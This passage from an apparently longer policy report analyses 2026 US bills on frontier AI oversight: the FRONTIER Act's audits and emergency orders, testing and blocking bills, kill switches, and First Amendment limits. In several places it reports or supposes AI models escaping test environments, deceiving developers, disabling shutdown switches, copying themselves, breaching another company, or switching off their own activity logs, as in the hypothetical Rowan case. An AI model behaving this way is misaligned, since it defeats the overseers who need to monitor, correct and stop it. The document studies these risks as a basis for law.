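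Easy reversal also lets the government correct mistakes, which matters because a sensible AI rule can become outdated within a year. Lutnick needed only a letter to lift the export restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days. The June order is an even better example for people who favor stronger oversight. If Congress had written the deregulatory policy of January 2025 into a statute and barred agencies from reviewing models, Trump could not have changed course without another vote in both chambers.

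The argument is strongest when officials reverse a policy because they have learned something. Trump's reversal in 2026 followed a change in what models could do. The repeal of Biden's order is harder to defend on these grounds. Republicans promised it in July 2024, two months before Commerce published the draft reporting rule. Trump then canceled the order before the department had collected any quarterly reports, so nobody could have known whether they would be useful.

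## The FRONTIER Act: a statute built on disclosure and audits

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and open their records to outside auditors. As introduced in July 2026, it would rarely require developers to fix weaknesses that auditors find. The main exception is a power to halt a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's November revisions would give officials a way to act short of halting a model.

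### From a 269-page draft to a nine-section bill

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the rules on frontier models were the most important part for many companies. The draft already provided for safety frameworks and licensed auditors.

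After collecting comments for seven weeks, the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill. They narrowed its override of state law and cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, a change praised in *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats.

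When the bill was introduced, Rep. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, argued for it by pointing out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, a month later, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models.

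### Whom the bill would cover

The July text from the House sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Model cards and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
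| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months, and a company must meet both tests to move up a tier. Its affiliates' money also counts, but the definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. It covers only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it excludes a parent that owns a developer directly.

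### What developers would publish

A large developer would have to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it considers before releasing a model or using one internally, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Regulations would set minimum requirements for these documents, but each company would choose its own risk thresholds. A company could also change its framework, for example by weakening a promise to pause, as several have done, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change.

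Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report, usually called a model card, by the day it releases a new model. The card would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the company had carried out under its framework. Since a small developer wouldn't need a framework, its model cards might contain no such results. A significant change in how a company offers a model, such as releasing its weights, would require a new card.

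Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they would have to explain each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy.

Model cards cover only models that a company makes available to outsiders. For models it uses internally, a large developer would instead send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks at least every three months.

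### Incident reports, and one developer's deadlines

Developers of every size would have to report critical safety incidents. Four kinds of event count: unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

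Suppose the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027. Larch, a hypothetical private company, has earned $400 million over three years. In May 2028 its AI spending over the previous 36 months passes $1 billion, and on June 1 it starts training its first model using more than 10^26 operations. Larch is now a large frontier developer and has 90 days to meet most of its new duties. It releases the model on October 2. At 9 a.m. on November 6, its security staff discover that an intruder has copied the weights.

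| Deadline | What Larch owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| August 30, 2028 | A safety framework | The public |
| August 30, 2028 | A registration statement naming every owner of 5% or more, and a fee | Commerce Department |
| August 30, 2028 | A contract with an outside compliance auditor | The auditor |
| Within 30 days of receiving the audit report | A summary and a redacted copy | The public; the redacted copy also goes to Commerce, the U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
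| At least every three months | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Commerce Department |
| October 2, 2028 | A model card | The public |
| November 7, 9 a.m. | A report, if the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A law enforcement agency |
| November 9, 9 a.m. | An incident report giving the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use | Commerce Department |

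If Larch sent its incident report ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. The bill sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, and the Accord's December timetable has the same gap.

Larch's customers might never hear about the theft. Incident reports are confidential, although state attorneys general can opt in to receive them. Congress and the president would get an annual report that combined the incidents and left out the companies' names.

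Employees could also provide information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the bill provides no similar channel for an employee who sees the company ignoring its framework, and does not protect employees from retaliation.

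### Two kinds of audit

An annual audit would examine whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. As under the Accord, a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

Only very large developers would have to let an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, judge whether the framework was good enough. An IVO could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it hard for the developer to soften a finding before officials see it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate.

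An IVO would test for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This cost-benefit test can permit a lot of risk. Suppose an IVO puts a model's benefits at $50 billion and the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 2%. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if the developer and its customers received most of the benefits. Nobody could estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

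The July bill also does little to make a developer follow an IVO's advice. A developer could face fines for refusing access or misstating its plans, but ignoring a recommendation is not a listed violation. The licensing regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which an official might read broadly as a power to require repairs. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

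Supporters see the reliance on private auditors as a strength. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that IVOs, unlike fixed rules, would let oversight evolve as fast as the technology. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws in it and expected it to be hard to pass.

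### The new under secretary and the penalties

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue three sets of regulations, after public comment, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the kinds of change to a model or framework that trigger new disclosures. That is a tight schedule for an office that doesn't exist yet, and the bill authorizes no money for it. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of the registry.

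The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, without a Senate vote. That would leave the office open to political pressure, which is already a concern at CAISI, the department's existing testing body. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

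The act would cap most fines at $1 million per violation per day, but the fine for failing to register would be only $10,000 a day. A company at the bottom of the very large tier spends $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $9.1 million a day, so a $1 million fine would add about 11% to its AI costs for that day. The same fine would more than double the daily AI costs of a company at the bottom of the large tier, which spends about $0.9 million a day.

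State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for these fines, so a president could not stop enforcement simply by telling the Justice Department to do nothing, as Trump did with the TikTok law. But the opt-in depends on regulations that the under secretary "may" write, and an unwilling under secretary might not write them. A state's case would also have to wait if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations. The Justice Department could then settle for a small sum, which might end the state's case too.

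### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model, including one in training or in purely internal use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have two stages:

- A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request.
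- A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose a model for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the secretary had the facts right. A judge could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could face ten years in prison.

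The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to meet when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. Officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military.

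### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Four of the changes respond to weaknesses in the July version:

- The government would assign evaluators to developers. In July, developers chose their own.
- Officials could issue corrective orders, which would give them a way to make a developer fix a problem before it became an emergency.
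- Developers would have to report near misses as well as actual incidents. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.
- An Office of AI Security would give the oversight work a permanent home in the Commerce Department.

The new version also leaves stronger state laws in place. But in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier bills then before Congress, because it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

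The bill may have lost its Republican support because of the revisions. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by December 4, although Trahan said they were still talking. Subramanyam had defended the July bill as imperfect but able to "actually pass this Congress". That is harder to argue for a bill with sponsors from only one party.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

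Financial auditing gives reason for doubt. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit.

The July bill addresses part of this problem. A compliance auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and satisfy the under secretary that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. The under secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first.

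None of this stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The bill does not explicitly ban auditors from selling consulting services to the developers they audit, and it does not require a periodic change of lead auditor, although the regulations could add both rules. After Enron, Congress put versions of both into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The bill also shields IVOs from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO whose careless work contributed to $5 billion in property damage would owe nothing. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under the July text that accountability would come mainly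 from the threat of losing a license. The practical case for the shield is that few insurers would cover a small auditor against a catastrophe claim.

Government assignment of auditors is the most promising of Trahan's changes. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar reform of pollution audits. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as meeting the limits, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show what assignment alone would do. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a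 model might deceive its developer.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

The sponsors answer that the bill should reach only the few companies with the most dangerous models. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that tying coverage to large investments would spare startups red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

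The spending tests ease one weakness of the 10^26 threshold, because most of the small companies that cross it as computing gets cheaper would only have to provide model cards and incident reports. But the developer of a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold would have no obligations under the bill, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it. The secretary could issue an emergency order against such a model only if it derived from one already under an order.

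The revenue test creates a different gap. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, set out to build superintelligence before selling any product. A lab that followed this plan would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because its revenue would never reach $50 million. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly reports on internal use, even though all of its models would be internal. Congress could close the gap by classifying a company as large if either its revenue or its spending is high enough.

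### Are there enough auditors?

The sponsors address a possible shortage of IVOs partly by delaying the requirement to hire one. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if Commerce never licensed one. But a single IVO with room for a single client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and the July text has no guidance for those that couldn't find an available IVO by the end of it.

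The work may not require many people. If six companies each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, all year, the total would be 36 specialists, plus managers and the separate compliance auditors. The difficulty is finding specialists who know frontier models well and are also independent of the industry, since the developers employ so many of the people with that knowledge. A strict under secretary might refuse licenses to capable evaluators such as METR because of their social ties to the industry, while a lenient one might license firms that are formally independent but have little independence in practice.

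The bill would let IVOs subcontract specialized work, so a large accounting firm could hold the license and hire a small research group to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably several months before any developer had to hire an IVO.

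## Bills that would let the government test or block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose auditor found a serious weakness could usually release the model anyway. Other proposals would have federal officials examine a model before release, and a few would let them block it. None has become law. A draft that three senators were negotiating in September 2026 contains the clearest power to block a model judged unsafe. The bills with more detailed terms would mostly give officials access to models or let them act after something has gone wrong.

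### How a release law differs from a disclosure law

A disclosure law controls what a developer must reveal about a model. A release law controls whether, or when, the developer may offer that model to customers. The easiest way to tell the designs apart is to ask what happens if officials do nothing:

- **Disclosure:** the developer publishes its documents and releases the model.
- **Mandatory access:** officials can test the model beforehand, but the release goes ahead on schedule.
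- **Blocking power:** the developer can release the model unless officials act in time.
- **License:** the developer has to wait until officials say yes, as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration.

An understaffed agency will tend to let dangerous models through if it must act to block a release, and to delay safe ones if developers need a license first. The choice between blocking and licensing matters most when tests are unfinished or their results are ambiguous.

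Lawmakers have proposed the stricter designs before. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence* bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The most drastic current proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

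### Warner's two bills

Virginia Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model, along with the weights and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency would then offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The law firm noted that the bill does not specify what happens if the agency needs more than 21 days or the developer disputes a result.

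The bill text from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This would include an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but a developer might not know until late in training whether the law applied.

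The minimum fine for withholding a model is $100,000 a day. At that rate, a company that sold an untested model for a year would owe $36.5 million, which a large developer might be willing to pay. A court could presumably impose a larger fine.

Warner's second bill is stronger. He asked the Senate to pass it on September 29, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to:

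- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put a safety plan in place;
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours when national security is in immediate danger.

The board could also set enforceable technical standards and security controls. This is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which each developer chooses its own risk thresholds. Roll Call does not mention a separate power to veto a release, so the board's influence over a particular model would depend on what its standards covered and how it could enforce them.

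Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, argued that companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put shareholders first if left to regulate themselves. He also said in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". That phrase could mean courts or outside evaluators, and the two readings would produce very different laws.

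### The Senate talks and the duty of care

Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft had two main elements, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan. It would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

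The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who saw the bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. But the talks had stalled by September 29, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

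A duty of care is the ordinary rule of American accident law. A company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and if it does not, it may have to pay for the damage. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.6% of $5 billion, or $30 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

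Under a duty of care, the developer decides when its model is safe enough to release, and a court or an agency may examine the decision later. A license instead requires officials to approve the model before release. A duty of care causes less delay, and the standard it sets can rise without a new regulation as safety methods improve. It can also apply to how a company trains a model and uses it internally, which a license to release does not cover.

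Liability is a weak deterrent when a company could not pay for the catastrophe it might cause. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. If it considers only its own finances, it will spend far too little on prevention. Fining careless developers before an accident happens would help, as would requiring insurance. Licensing avoids the problem because officials can refuse a model whose possible damage nobody could pay for.

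The wording of the duty would also matter a great deal, because a duty to have the "goal" of preventing a catastrophe is easier to meet than a duty to take reasonable care to prevent one.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation program

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer had complied with an Energy Department testing program. To comply, the developer would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for, which could include code, training data and weights. This requirement falls short of a license because a developer could release its model even if it failed every test.

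The program would run classified tests, including attempts by skilled red teams to get around a model's safeguards. Officials would estimate the likelihood of loss of control, misuse by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", which the bill defines as a model deceiving its designers or operators. They would then send the developer a report and recommend containment measures.

The penalty is much tougher than Warner's. A developer that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day, the most the FRONTIER Act would allow for a typical violation. The bill sets no maximum penalty and no appeal procedure, though a company could presumably challenge the Energy Department in court under general administrative law.

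The program is also meant to advise Congress on permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

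Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it a de facto regulatory scheme certain to become active regulation, because developers would face penalties for withholding information. Both descriptions are defensible, since the department could not order changes to a model, but it would hold every frontier developer's code and weights, and few companies would want to release a model against its advice.

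### The kill switch bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a kill switch bill in the Senate. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have one in the House. The terms below come from the House bill, and the Senate version may differ.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not regulate release at all. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could then order a developer to use that ability after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event count:

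- The model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two require no harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover an agent that deleted a few files while pursuing its own goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor one might justify only slowing the service or suspending one feature.

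Events during red-teaming and other structured testing do not count. This exception may exclude the case that inspired the bill. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the breach of the AI startup Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That breach happened during an evaluation of the models' hacking abilities, though Homeland Security could argue that the evaluation was no longer "structured testing" once the models had attacked another company.

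The bill covers models that would cost more than $100 million to train at cloud-computing prices, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Unlike a threshold based on a fixed number of operations, a dollar threshold exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper, unless officials adjust it. The bill would require them to update the definitions every year.

A switch may also fail when it is most needed. Semafor noted that models had already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. A switch also would not work on downloaded copies of an open model. A working switch could interrupt every business that relied on the model, so the bill directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could be moved to a backup or an earlier version.

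### Anthropic's proposals, and the bills compared

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for a federal law. Quartz (2026) reported that it called for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The rules would apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The framework would therefore cover a lab that spent heavily on research before selling anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave such a lab in its lowest tier. One of the framework's four risks is AI that speeds up AI development, which the other bills do not treat as a separate danger.

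Anthropic later circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

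The table leaves out the SAFE AI Act, which was still an outline in November 2026.

| Proposal | What triggers government action | Who decides | What officials must prove | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | A planned release | Board in the Commerce Department | Nothing, to get access; a breach, to enforce a standard | Access 45 days before release | None reported |
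| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A model judged unsafe | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusal to take part or hand over materials | Energy Department requests the materials | Refusal; no need to show danger | Ban applies automatically | No special procedure |
| House AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | That the incident has occurred | Developer must obey as soon as practicable | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
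| Anthropic's October draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The imminent risk | Depends on the court | Presumably a higher court |

### One worrying test under three bills

Suppose a developer called Rowan is large enough for all three bills to cover it and plans to release a model on September 1, 2028. In June its testers find that the model switched off the software that records its actions in six of 200 simulated office tasks. Rowan retrains the model, and the figure falls to one in 200. Nobody can tell whether the model now misbehaves less or has become better at recognizing tests.

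Under Warner's second bill, Rowan would have to give the AI Safety Board access by July 18. If the board had already issued a standard requiring activity logs that a model cannot switch off, Rowan would have to fix the problem or risk a penalty. Without such a standard, the board would know about the problem but might have no rule it could use to stop the release.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would probably classify the behavior as scheming, because the model had tried to subvert oversight. In its report, the department would recommend ways to contain the model, but Rowan could still release it on September 1. If Rowan had refused to hand over its training data, it would owe at least $1 million a day and could not release even a harmless model.

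The June result would not count as a covered incident under the House AI Kill Switch Act, because it came from structured testing. If the model went on sale, handled a million tasks a day and behaved as it did in the last test, it would switch off the recording software about 5,000 times a day, and each time could be a covered incident.

If the Homeland Security secretary ordered a shutdown at noon on September 22, Rowan would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have until noon on September 24 to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. Rowan could go to the federal appeals court in Washington until November 21. Ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

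So Warner's bill would stop the release only if somebody had foreseen the problem, and the other two would not stop it at all. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft might stop it, depending on what "unsafe" came to mean. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would struggle to persuade a court that one failure in 200 office tasks was an imminent catastrophe.

### Delay and expertise

A 45-day wait would delay each release, but it need not reduce the number of releases, because a company can work on its next model in the meantime. The wait would be compulsory for every competitor in the American market, so it would remove the head start that made skipping tests profitable for Alder and Birch. Companies could run their own final tests during the wait.

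The wait would do more harm in two situations. Defenders may need a model that finds software flaws before attackers get a similar one, and six weeks is a long time to wait for it. Developers also update their models frequently, and if every update counted as a new model, the law would delay security fixes, so it would need an exception for them. Chinese open models are an even harder problem, because Americans could download one whose developer had never contacted the board.

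The objection about expertise is more serious. The Commerce Department's testing body is small, and Chemical Facility Security News noted that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money for its program. A 21-day or 45-day window is useful only if the agency has enough staff ready to use it. Otherwise officials will approve models they do not understand or block them out of caution.

Supporters of these bills can argue that the government already has relevant expertise. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Security Agency knows a good deal about hacking. For some weapons risks, officials have classified knowledge that no developer has. They are less prepared to judge whether a model is deceiving its developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bring in outside assessors where feasible. Officials also wouldn't need to match a developer's research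 ability to notice that it had skipped an important test.

Controls on release also come late. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access. A model that escaped during training or internal use could do serious harm before the company sought to release it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover such a model, so the disclosure bill is stricter in this respect.

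### Political abuse of a blocking power

Officials who can block a dangerous model can also use that power to threaten a company they dislike, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made this easy to imagine. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about "unpredictable oversight" of new models and "opaque standards" for judging their risks (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An administration could also abuse its discretion by approving a friendly company's model without proper scrutiny.

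The best reply is that presidents already have ways to stop a model, with fewer safeguards than a good statute would provide. The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models are an example. The House AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate order, a report to Congress and access to a court. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic itself called for a blocking power while fighting the Pentagon over being blacklisted.

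But the reply holds only if the new law replaces the old powers, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly would. The House AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so a hostile administration could use it alongside export controls. Its broad definition of an incident would also make it easy to find a pretext for doing so. An independent board would offer little protection, because the president can now probably dismiss its members.

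Anthropic's October draft would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model, which is the strongest safeguard against abuse. But going to court takes time, and judges know less about AI than the agencies do. A reasonable compromise would let officials stop a model for a week or two on their own authority and then require them to prove their case in court.

### First Amendment challenges

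Developers could argue that a ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed it would harm national security.

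Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

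A blocking power would be most likely to survive in court under the second approach. A frontier model's weights are numbers that no person can read as an argument, and officials would be worried about what the model could do. If a court accepted this reasoning, the government would have to show that the restriction served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used that standard when it upheld the TikTok law in 2025.

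The government would have a harder case if it stopped a researcher from publishing open weights, because that is more like publication than a paid service is. Users might also claim a right to receive a model's output. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other judges may disagree. A ban based on the political views in a model's output would almost certainly fail.

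In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. If judges applied those procedural rules to AI models, Anthropic's October draft would fit them well, but an open-ended license would not.

Disclosure laws are also open to challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, but this rule does not cover opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children. The court thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject,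 and that keeping the reports confidential did not solve the problem.

A law could probably require a developer to report how many times a model switched off its logs, because that number is a fact. An explanation of why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable looks more like an opinion. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks, which must explain how a company assesses catastrophic risk, may therefore be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than a rule that only gives government testers access to the model. Congress could reduce that exposure by asking companies to report test results, incidents and security measures, and leaving the judgment about risk to officials.

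## How federal law overrides state law, and the attempts so far

Congress could displace every state law on frontier AI with one clause in a statute, but it has not done so. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 and failed. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. By the end of November 2026, the order had not led to a court ruling against any of them. The bills now under discussion differ mainly in which state rules they would displace and whether states could keep stricter ones.

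### Three kinds of preemption

Federal law prevails over state law because of the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which lists the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties as the "supreme Law of the Land". Judges recognize three kinds of preemption:

- **Express:** Congress lists in a statute the kinds of state law it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
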